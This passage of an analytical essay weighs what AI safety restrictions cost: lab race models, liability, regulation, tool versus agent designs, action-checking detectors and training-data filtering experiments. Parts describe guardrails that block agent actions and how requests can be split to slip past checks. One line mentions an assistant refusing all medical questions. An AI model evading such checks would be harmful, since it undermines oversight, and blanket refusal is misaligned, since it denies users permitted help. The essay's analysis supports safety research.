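UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. Gan finds that one lab's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as if the same limit applied to all three labs.

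In the model, labs would also slow down as much as under a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all three, so each would bear the full hazard it added. In practice, publication is delayed and labs keep some research private, which would bring back part of the race. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the findings too.

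Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so labs in the model gain as much as before from going faster. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Making the accord law would not change this, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

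This is a good argument that the accord will not slow a race like the one in the model, but it does not show that the accord is useless. Gan does not model how well audits detect or correct dangerous behaviour, or the possibility that requiring a lab to pass an audit before releasing a system would slow the lab down.

### When competition makes firms wait

Competition can go wrong in other ways besides racing too fast. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. Releasing a product shows for certain whether it is safe, while testing misses some unsafe products. For example, if 30% of products are unsafe and tests catch 80% of those, a product that passes still has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market.

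If the tests are very accurate, the firms learn nothing more by releasing early and would jointly do better to wait. But each may release early anyway to get the larger share, sometimes only because it expects the other to. If the tests are poor and the two products are very similar, each firm may instead want the other to release first and reveal whether both products are safe. Sometimes neither releases, even though the firms would make more profit together if both did.

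Choi and colleagues also work out how much a firm should pay for an accident if it has no competitors. The answer is less than the full harm:

L = D/(1 + C)

L is the firm's liability, D is the total harm, and C is the benefit to customers, all measured in units of the firm's profit from a safe product. If an accident causes harm of 80 and customers gain three times as much as the firm, the right liability is 20. The firm receives only a quarter of the benefits of a safe product, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back some products worth releasing. With two firms, the right liability aligns their joint interests with society's, but each may still try to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage, which limits what their model implies about irreversible catastrophes.

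### When customers pay for safety

The case against a general race to the bottom is strongest for ordinary errors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The chatbot makes customer service cheaper but sometimes does harm, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice to someone who asks about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce these errors by paying for more safety training.

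An agency's cost per unit of sales is

c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much errors cost the agency, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. The second term has the same form as the data term in a scaling law. If b is $2 and β is 0.5, errors cost the agency 20 cents per unit with 100 training examples, 10 cents with 400 and 2 cents with 10,000.

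Safer models are cheaper to use in this market because they cause fewer costly errors. An agency that lowers its costs can sell more, and some of the extra sales come from its competitors. Those sales add little to the agencies' joint profit, so each agency has more reason to invest in safety when it decides alone than when they all decide together. If β is 0.5 and the agencies' services are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that two competing agencies each aim for about 1.4 times the amount of safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. Five agencies each aim for about 2.4 times that amount.

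Adding competitors does not always make products safer. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount that each aims for by about a quarter, because each agency sells less and so saves less by reducing its errors. Competition still makes the agencies invest more than they would if they cooperated.

The provider may invest too little for a different reason. Its safety training helps every agency, but it gets only part of the benefit back in fees. Suppose it gets half the gain from each agreement, charges a subscription, and provides data that are only partly useful for the agencies' tasks (Tsoy's ρ, set here at 0.5). When the agencies also do some safety training, the provider collects only a quarter of the amount of data that would be best for the industry. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately, after the provider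 has decided how much to invest.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that follow a scaling law. The model also assumes that errors cost the agency money, so b excludes harm to strangers that the agency never pays for. Tsoy's result also does not show that safety constraints leave usefulness intact, because any usefulness lost when a model is as safe as the agency wants is already part of a, and the extra data only bring the model closer to that balance. The result is good evidence against the selection claim for errors that sellers pay for, but little evidence for or against the restriction claim.

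### Why a weak rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar supply chain and finds that a weak safety rule on the downstream firm can make the product less safe. Its simplest example shows why. The provider and the firm each add some safety to a product, and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which they share equally. Each party's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5. The provider gets 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875.

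Suppose a new law forbids the firm to sell a product with a safety level below 0.4. The product already passes, with a level of 0.5. But under the law, if the provider adds nothing, the firm has to add the whole 0.4 itself. The provider then gets half of the revenue, 0.2, and pays nothing. This is more than the 0.1875 it earns when it invests, so it stops investing, and the safety level falls to 0.4. Without the law, stopping would have lowered the provider's profit, because the firm would have added only its usual 0.25.

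Rules that bind both companies can work much better. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles, and each company earns 0.25 from it instead of 0.1875. The companies could not have agreed to this on their own, because each would have gained by investing less than it promised.

Weak rules on firms do not backfire in Tsoy's model, as they can in Laufer and colleagues' model. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to the competition and bargaining that their model leaves out. The costs are probably the main reason. In Tsoy's model, every training example costs the same, so a firm that invests at all keeps adding data until it reaches a fixed total. If the provider contributes less, the firm adds more even without a law, and a rule below that total changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues'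 example, the firm adds 0.25 whatever the provider does, and it makes up for a smaller contribution from the provider only when the law requires it. Bargaining matters less, since Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules could still backfire when the two companies negotiated how to share the revenue.

Which economic model fits better depends on the type of safety work. A travel agency can probably buy more examples of good answers about cancellations at a fairly steady price. It would have a much harder time removing dangerous knowledge from an AI model someone else trained, so a weak rule seems more dangerous there. In both economic models, a minimum standard for the provider alone does not reduce safety, although Tsoy warns that a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

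### Which harms markets reward companies for preventing

The race models and Tsoy's model are compatible because they concern different harms. Markets reward a company for preventing a harm if people can trace it to the seller, the customer bears it, and it happens often. The harm from the travel agency's bad advice meets all three conditions, while a catastrophe that strikes everyone once may meet none.

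In the first game, tracing a harm to the lab that caused it can matter a lot. Suppose that lab bears the whole cost of an accident. Being Careful together is then stable if the accident costs more than about 71, which is close to the earlier figure of 78. But being Fast together stops being stable at about 161 instead of 462, because a lab can now avoid most of the cost by being Careful even if its competitor is Fast.

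If customers bear the harm themselves, they have a reason to pay more for a safer product or to stop using a dangerous one. This reduces the advantage of being Fast. In the first game, lowering a lone Fast lab's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6 was enough to make Careful the better choice. Customers have no such reason when the victims are strangers. The company may then have no reason to act unless it faces liability, even if everyone knows who caused the harm.

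Repetition gives customers and sellers a record to judge by. If a chatbot gives bad advice in 1% of conversations, an agency with 10,000 conversations will have about 100 cases to learn from. A system with a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and during that time it will look as safe as a system with no such risk. Liability is also less effective against very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If each lab in the first game were worth 300, an accident could cost it at most 300, which is less than the 462 needed to stop both labs from being Fast.

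The seller of the office assistant from the earlier example therefore has good commercial reasons to prevent wrong payments, because customers will notice them and complain. It has less reason to prevent leaks of customers' data, because customers may never find out where a leak came from. It has the least reason to stop fraudsters from using the assistant against strangers, unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

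## Arguments about limited designs: what is lost when a system may do less

How much a company gains by leaving out a safety constraint depends partly on what the constraint takes away. One long-running argument about this concerns autonomy. A tool AI gives information or advice and leaves the action to a person, while an agent AI acts by itself. Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of tool AI, described the two as differing in a single step. Both calculate which action would best serve some purpose, but the tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, while the agent carries it out.

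The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that turning an agent into a tool loses much more than convenience. Gwern expects customers to prefer agents because they want things done, and also thinks that systems that act will learn more and so become better even at giving advice.

### The price of asking first

Gwern's commercial argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part took. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

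Suppose the office assistant from the earlier example has to perform 200 actions that take one second each. On its own, it finishes in 3 minutes 20 seconds. If the user spends one minute reviewing each action, the task takes 3 hours 20 minutes longer. Making the software ten times faster would save only three minutes. A competing assistant that never asked for review would finish about 60 times faster.

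The restriction looks much less severe when compared with having no assistant. If each action would take the user ten minutes by hand, the whole job would take 33 hours, and the assistant that asks still saves 90% as much time as the unrestricted one. If each action would take only two minutes by hand, it saves about half as much. Approval therefore removes a larger share of the benefit when tasks are quick to do by hand. But a seller has to worry about a competitor whose assistant is 60 times faster, even when customers would get most of the benefit either way.

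Requiring human approval may also not make anyone safer. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person plays with the help of a program. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click. A user who has approved 199 correct payments probably won't read the 200th carefully. Approval then still takes the full three hours but prevents little harm. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but a weaker one against requiring it for a few important actions.

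### Does acting make a system more capable?

Gwern's argument about learning would matter even if customers were content with advice. A system that chooses its own data can learn from far less of it. Suppose an AI has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. It would need roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures to find the answer to within a degree or two, but only ten if it chooses each temperature itself, because it can then halve the remaining range with every test.

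AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached a professional standard by learning to predict human moves, and then a superhuman one by playing against itself. Gwern also makes the logical argument that an agent with enough data to learn when acting doesn't help should never do worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act.

Much of this is compatible with strict limits on what a finished product may do. AlphaGo practised on a simulated board. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside the computer, such as which part of a picture to examine or which data to train on. A developer can allow all of these and still forbid the system to send an email or pay an invoice.

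The argument is stronger where a system can learn only from real consequences. YouTube once switched from a program that predicted the next video to one that used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Gwern quotes the lead researcher, who called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the new program could lead users "toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar videos. This is evidence that YouTube benefited, but it doesn't show whether viewers were better off.

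Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to continue. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also says that labs are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

### Designs that restrict something narrower

Some proposals for limited designs let AI do more than give advice. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) would limit each system but not what AI can do overall. Customers would buy services such as translation, driving or spacecraft design, each with a bounded task and limited time and computing power. Some of these services could be agents. If someone needed a service that didn't exist, other services would develop it. Drexler concludes that the collection could do everything a single all-purpose agent could, so the agent would offer "no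 compelling value". Developers could also test each component separately and use independent systems to check one another's proposals. In security, people could choose between strategies at their own pace while the systems handled whatever needed a fast response.

Drexler's claim would fail if one general system did the same work better or more cheaply than many bounded ones. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review written four years later, he concedes that he had expected specialised systems, but a single technology, the large language model, turned out to provide translation, conversation and programming. He thinks this significantly, but not decisively, weakens his argument that an all-purpose system would be more complicated to build. He adds that companies still adapt general models to particular tasks, which makes the models cheaper and more reliable.

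The evidence counts more against narrow training than against narrow permissions, since a model trained on almost everything can still be limited to one task. Drexler admits that there is no clear line between a safe service and a dangerous agent. He also expects particular difficulty with people who build agents for open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and take no actions. It would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could still speed up science, including the design of experiments, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

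The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had set. If this worked, the office assistant could book travel and pay invoices without waiting a minute for its user each time. This would preserve the benefits of autonomy, but it would require building an agent as well as the Scientist AI.

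The proposal would fail if a system that never acts turned out to be much worse at science, as Gwern's argument about learning would suggest, or if goal-directed behaviour emerged in it anyway. Bengio and colleagues describe ways to prevent such behaviour, and they expect more computing power to make the system both safer and more accurate. But these are predictions from a research plan, about a system that did not yet exist. Karnofsky's description of tools and agents also implies that the restriction lasts only as long as the owner wants to keep it, because anyone who controls a very good predictor can write a program that uses it to find the action that would best achieve a goal and then performs that action.

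Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), he opposes building systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He would accept systems with one of these properties, or two with more care. For example, AlphaGo is very capable but narrow, while a program that bids in auctions acts alone but is neither general nor especially capable. Companies could combine such components into larger systems that people can monitor.

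In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre claims that "we may lose surprisingly little" this way, because we already have physicists and medical researchers, who mainly need better tools. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real loss. His claim would be wrong if only a system with all three properties could solve some important problems, and the design would be unsafe if people could easily assemble permitted tools into a forbidden system. Nobody can yet rule out either. Aguirre also wants any autonomous system to come with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. One method is mathematical proof, but it currently works only for quite short programs and simple properties.

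### Spending more on the dangerous actions

Developers could also leave most actions unchecked and pay for expensive checks only on the few that might do serious harm. Suppose 1% of a system's actions are dangerous, and checking makes each of those cost 20 times as much. If an unchecked action costs 1, the average cost is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19, a rise of 19%. Checking every action would raise the cost by 1,900%. In general, the increase is p(k − 1), where p is the share of actions checked and k is the cost of a checked action divided by the cost of an unchecked one.

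This is a strong reply to the assumption that thorough safety work must make a product uncompetitive. But the 19% figure holds only if the developer can perfectly recognise the dangerous 1% of actions. The table shows what happens to 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, when a detector makes mistakes.

| Detector | Actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Rise in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
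| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 19% |
| Catches 90% of dangerous actions and flags 5% of harmless ones | 585 | 10 | 111% |
| Catches 99% of dangerous actions and flags 20% of harmless ones | 2,079 | 1 | 395% |

Because harmless actions are much more common than dangerous ones, even a low rate of false alarms accounts for most of the loss. The developer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more dangerous actions.

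Real mistakes may be worse than the table suggests because they won't be random. A fraudster who knows that the assistant checks large payments will ask for several small ones. Some harm also comes from steps that each look innocent, such as looking up a colleague's address, then her calendar, then her travel plans.

Developers can avoid some of this by requiring dangerous actions to pass through one place, as companies do when they give only a few employees access to the bank account. If the assistant can pay money only through a separate program, that program can apply the expensive check to every payment to a new recipient, and nobody has to judge which payments look suspicious. This approach works poorly for leaks of private information, because any email might contain some.

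Leike thought that even a 10% tax might drive customers away. But a hospital may gladly pay 20 times as much for a safer decision about a patient's drugs, since it would bear much of the cost of a mistake. A customer has no such reason to pay for checks that protect strangers from fraud, however small the average cost.

### Losing revenue and gaining overall

People who argue about what is lost when a system is restricted often don't specify whose losses they are counting. Suppose an approval step lowers a seller's profit from 100 to 80 and its customers' benefit from 300 to 260, but cuts the harm to outsiders from 150 to 40. The seller and its customers are worse off, yet the total benefit net of harm rises from 250 to 300. If outsiders had suffered only 80 without the approval step, the total would have fallen from 320 to 300, though the seller would have lost the same amount of profit.

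Lost sales are a poor measure of how much a restriction harms society, because they can understate the harm as well as overstate it. If an assistant refuses all medical questions, the company may lose few subscriptions, while users who can't afford a doctor lose a great deal.

### When it pays to wait

The same distinction applies to delay, which restricts everyone's use of a system for a time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a technology when people learn about its dangers over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, starting slowly and then speeding up.

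An example with invented numbers shows why it can be better to delay adopting an AI system. Hospitals could use a system for ten years, with a benefit of 10 a year. There is a 20% chance that it also does harm of 30 a year, and hospitals can't remove it once they depend on it. Adopting it now has an expected value of 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40. If waiting a year would reveal whether the system is harmful, hospitals could adopt it only if it was safe, and the expected value would be 0.8 × 90 = 72.

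This depends on two assumptions. If hospitals could remove the system after a year, starting now would be worth 76, slightly more than waiting. If people can discover the harm only by using the system, waiting teaches them nothing and lowers the value from 40 to 36. In that case, a trial in a tenth of hospitals while the rest wait for the result is worth 68.8, because it provides most of the information and avoids most of the risk.

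In the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, faster progress can be a reason to go more slowly if the damages are large and grow in proportion to the technology's productivity. If faster growth doubled the ten-year benefits and harms in the hospital example but left the first year's benefit at 10, the advantage of waiting over adopting now would rise from 32 to 72. A year's delay would give up the same benefit as before, but the information gained would help prevent twice the harm.

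Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt the technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damages. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively propose a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. Regulators would then have to recognise where the danger is, as developers do, and could also discourage useful inventions. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

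When the possible harm is extinction, nobody can learn from it afterwards. Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the model of data ownership with Tonetti, asks how much of this risk would be worth accepting for economic growth. In Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, AI makes people richer for each year they use it but might also kill everyone. The Markus Academy (2023) summary explains that a planner chooses how many years to use AI, so as to maximise the probability of survival multiplied by the well-being of the survivors. The planner should stop when

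g = δV

Here g is the yearly growth that AI brings, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and V is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. V rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from extra money.

Suppose g is 10%, δ is 1% and V starts at 6. The planner should then stop when V reaches 10. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, this takes 40 years, during which incomes rise about 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. The Digital Speaker's *AI* reports nearly the same figures from Jones's work. But if well-being has a ceiling, and even unlimited wealth could raise it by only a sixth, the planner stops after four and a half years in one standard version of this assumption, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never start under either assumption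 about well-being.

The answer therefore depends mostly on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich, and economic data are not enough to determine this for incomes 55 times today's. It also changes if AI lengthens lives. Someone who cares only about expected years of life would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death for a system that doubled life expectancy, while anyone who also counts future generations would accept far less risk.

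The same formula can compare a restricted system with an unrestricted one. Suppose the restriction halves growth to 5% a year, and both systems run for 40 years. Incomes then rise about 7-fold instead of 55-fold. Even if every doubling of income is equally valuable, the restricted system is better as long as it cuts the yearly risk from 1% to below about 0.44%. The restriction therefore has to remove slightly more than half of the risk to be worth the lost income.

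A pause is another option. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a forum post prompted by *The AI Dilemma*, calculates when a pause is worthwhile. After correcting an error in the post's code in August 2025, its author reported that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

### Which benefits need autonomy or generality

Autonomy matters most when a person would be too slow, as in driving or stopping a cyberattack, and when there are so many small tasks that checking them takes nearly as long as doing them. It matters much less when something else is slower than the person. If developing a drug takes six years, mostly in clinical trials, and researchers spend two weeks of that approving an AI's choices, Amdahl's law implies that removing the approvals would save at most 0.6% of the time. But if better simulations cut the whole process to 20 weeks, the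 same two weeks would be 10% of it, and the pressure to remove the approvals would grow.

A system can have general knowledge without having general permission to act. Drexler gives the example of translation, where broad knowledge of the world improves the result but the system needs permission only to translate. Narrow permissions are a bigger drawback when a job spans several fields or when nobody foresaw it. The user then has to coordinate several systems or ask for wider access, which takes time but rarely makes the job impossible.

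Replacing a whole employee is the benefit that most clearly requires a system to be both general and autonomous, because a job consists of many different tasks and an employer saves little if someone else has to supervise each one. Companies may expect to earn the most from this use. But part of what the employer saves is income that the worker loses, so forbidding such systems would probably harm society less than it would harm their sellers. In medical research, translation and most expert advice, restricted systems could probably provide most of the benefit, though people would wait longer for some of it.

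## Experiments on models: the cost of restricting training data

To measure how much a restriction on training data reduces a model's performance, researchers can train one model with the restriction and one without it, then compare them. This is more direct than the evidence on limiting a system's autonomy, where estimates of the loss still rest mostly on argument. The data restrictions tested so far protect privacy, respect the wishes of people who own the text, or keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The comparison is most reliable when the two models are otherwise identical, but training such a pair is expensive, so most of the models compared this way are small.

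### Privacy

Language models can memorise parts of their training text, including personal details, and repeat them later. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect training, and a number called ε measures how strict the limit is. Google's VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters released in 2025, has an ε of 2. This means that the probability of any given training result with a particular passage in the data is at most e², or about 7.4, times the probability without it, plus about one in nine billion.

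Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the model's parameters, applies the average change, and repeats with another batch. Differentially private training also shrinks any example's change that exceeds a fixed size (called clipping) before averaging. It then adds random noise to the average to hide whether any particular example was in the batch.

The noise can easily obscure what the model should learn. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report Google's training settings in *VaultGemma*. At Google's noise setting, with a batch of 1,000 examples, the total noise across a billion parameters would be about 19 times as large as the largest average change the examples could produce. Google instead used batches of about 518,000 examples, which reduced the noise to about 4% of that maximum change.

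Such large batches are the main reason private training needs so much computing power. Each example had 1,024 tokens and training took 100,000 steps, so VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through its training data. That is 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. With the same computing power, Google could have trained an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio.

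The table compares VaultGemma with two ordinary models. The first three rows come from Sinha and colleagues, and the last two from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measures how many of the factual claims in a model's answers are correct.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
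|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in answers about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in answers about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older data and training methods. But the table also omits the larger ordinary model that Google could have trained with the same amount of computation.

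VaultGemma does worst on trivia, where its score is little more than a quarter of Gemma 3's. This is probably because clipping and noise keep the model from learning much about anything that appears in only a few documents, whether it is a rare historical fact or a stranger's phone number.

In return, the model seems to memorise very little. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model sometimes did. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result suggests, because it covers one passage of 1,024 tokens and not a person. Google's data could include the same document up to seven times, and for a passage that appears seven times, the guaranteed limit rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million, which offers almost no protection.

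More computing power cannot always make up for the loss of quality. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters with 18 different amounts of noise. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, the best model had only about 114 million parameters, and beyond a certain amount of computing power, adding more hardly helped. Larger batches reduce the noise in the average. But they also use each person's record more often, so the program has to add more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee, and eventually the two effects cancel out.

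After that point, a company can improve the model only by weakening the privacy guarantee, finding better methods or collecting data from more people. McKenna and colleagues suggest that the best way to train a private model with a billion parameters could involve data from a billion people, even with a loose guarantee (ε of about 10). Differential privacy therefore protects each record but makes it more valuable to have many records, which favours companies that already have the most users.

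### Permission

Website owners can ask AI companies not to collect their pages by listing the companies' programs in a file called robots.txt. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how respecting these requests affects model performance. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that blocked AI companies as of January 2025, even if it had added the block only recently. This removed 8% of the text. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

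The two models did about equally well on general knowledge, with the unrestricted model averaging 42.5% over ten tests and the restricted one 42.8%. The restricted model's lead comes from a single test, without which it would trail by 0.3 points. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers from the reduced collection, the average was still 42.6%.

One reason model performance falls only slightly is that opting out does not remove copies of an owner's work on other sites. Many news articles are copied to sites that may not block AI crawlers. In the reduced collection, the share of documents containing a long passage that matched the *New York Times* was still three-quarters of its original level. Publishers who opt out may therefore get less protection than they expect, and a rule that also removed the copies could reduce performance further.

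Both models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment tested the effect of losing certain kinds of text, not that of having less text. Having less text probably has a small effect too, since returns to data diminish. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, removing 8% of 15 trillion tokens raises a model's loss by only about 0.001.

A stricter rule would allow only text whose owners have given permission, instead of all text whose owners have not refused. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including court decisions, research papers, old books and computer code. They trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on their collection did best on tests of academic and scientific knowledge. The model trained on FineWeb, a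 collection of ordinary web pages, did better on most other tests, especially tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest their collection has too few personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport.

They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The version trained on one trillion tokens beat ordinary models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and was particularly good at programming. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the smaller models, because the other developers used different methods as well as different data, and some of their models were two years old.

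Kandpal and colleagues trained the second version of Comma on two trillion tokens by repeating the same mixture of text, with up to 16 passes through some sources. It was still competitive with ordinary models trained on the same number of tokens. The team also excluded text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can freely license the output of a model that learned from unlicensed text. A strict permission requirement could therefore exclude much synthetic data, which would otherwise be an obvious substitute for the missing text.

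*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest models trained under a permission rule, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained them on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The developers applied the robots.txt requests of January 2025 to older copies of the web as well, and filtered out personal information and toxic text. To make passages harder to learn word for word, their training method skipped some tokens when correcting the model's predictions. This suppressed verbatim copying even of passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

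Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus is among the best fully open models on multilingual tests and beats some models whose developers published the weights but not the data. Apertus shows that developers can respect opt-outs at a fairly large scale. Nobody trained a 70-billion-parameter version without the restrictions, so Apertus doesn't show how much they affect performance.

### Specialised knowledge

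Restrictions that hardly affect a model's general knowledge could matter more in fields where a few publishers own much of the best text, and medicine may be one. Among the 50 sites that lost the most pages in Fan and colleagues' experiment, nine medical sites accounted for about 10 billion tokens, compared with about one billion for ten news sites.

Fan and colleagues took a restricted model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked medical sites. Adding those sites raised its score on questions about medical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. These gains are not much larger than the random variation between models. For example, adding blocked mathematics and science sites raised the health and science score by 1.1 points. In a shorter version of the experiment,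 the medical sites barely changed either score.

The evidence that restricting training data makes models worse at medical tasks is therefore suggestive but weak. If it does, a company could avoid the loss by buying licences from a few publishers, which would be much easier than negotiating with millions of website owners. But those publishers could charge a high price, because fewer free sources could replace them.

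### Dangerous biology

A safety restriction on training data is meant to make a model worse at something, so the important questions are whether it succeeds and what else the model loses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and compared them with an identical model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text.

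The filter first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further review. A small language model can then check whether each remaining document is about the dangerous subject. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 chips and required less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

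O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of abilities unrelated to biology, including common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge of 53 other academic subjects. On questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They also resisted further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. This resistance matters most for models with published weights.

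The effect on related but harmless biology is harder to assess. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology but excluded virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap so much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. A model might therefore become less useful to a vaccine researcher without scoring lower on harmless abilities.

The filter also removes a lot of harmless text. In the last phase of training, the list of terms alone would have removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the second check reduced this to 5.0%.

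The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when given a document containing the answer. This is a weakness if anyone can supply the document, but it could help a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could let approved researchers connect the model to a library of the removed text, while everyone else would use the model without it.

Filtering seems to work better for keeping a model from learning precise facts than general habits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other experiments in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. One explanation is that a model needs some examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. A developer therefore cannot assume that filtering will cheaply solve every safety problem.

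### Which costs last

| Restriction and source | Size and data | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (Sinha and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters, 13 trillion tokens seen about four times | Gemma 3, which used newer methods | 20 points lower on easy science questions, 29 points lower on trivia |
| Respecting opt-outs (Fan and colleagues) | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Same model without the restriction | No clear general loss, perhaps 2 points in medicine |
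| Openly licensed text only (Kandpal and colleagues) | 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens, and 7 billion on up to 2 trillion | Same small model on other text, and older 7-billion-parameter models | Better on academic knowledge, worse on everyday common sense |
| Opt-outs and other filters (Hernández-Cano and colleagues) | Up to 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Other developers' open models | Competitive on multilingual tests |
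| Filtering dangerous biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | Same model without the restriction | No loss seen outside biology, less than 1% extra computing |

Differential privacy reduces model performance the most because it limits what a model can learn from each document. The other methods remove some documents and let the model learn normally from the rest, which often contain the same information. If a fact appears on 100 websites and eight opt out, the model can still learn it from the other 92.

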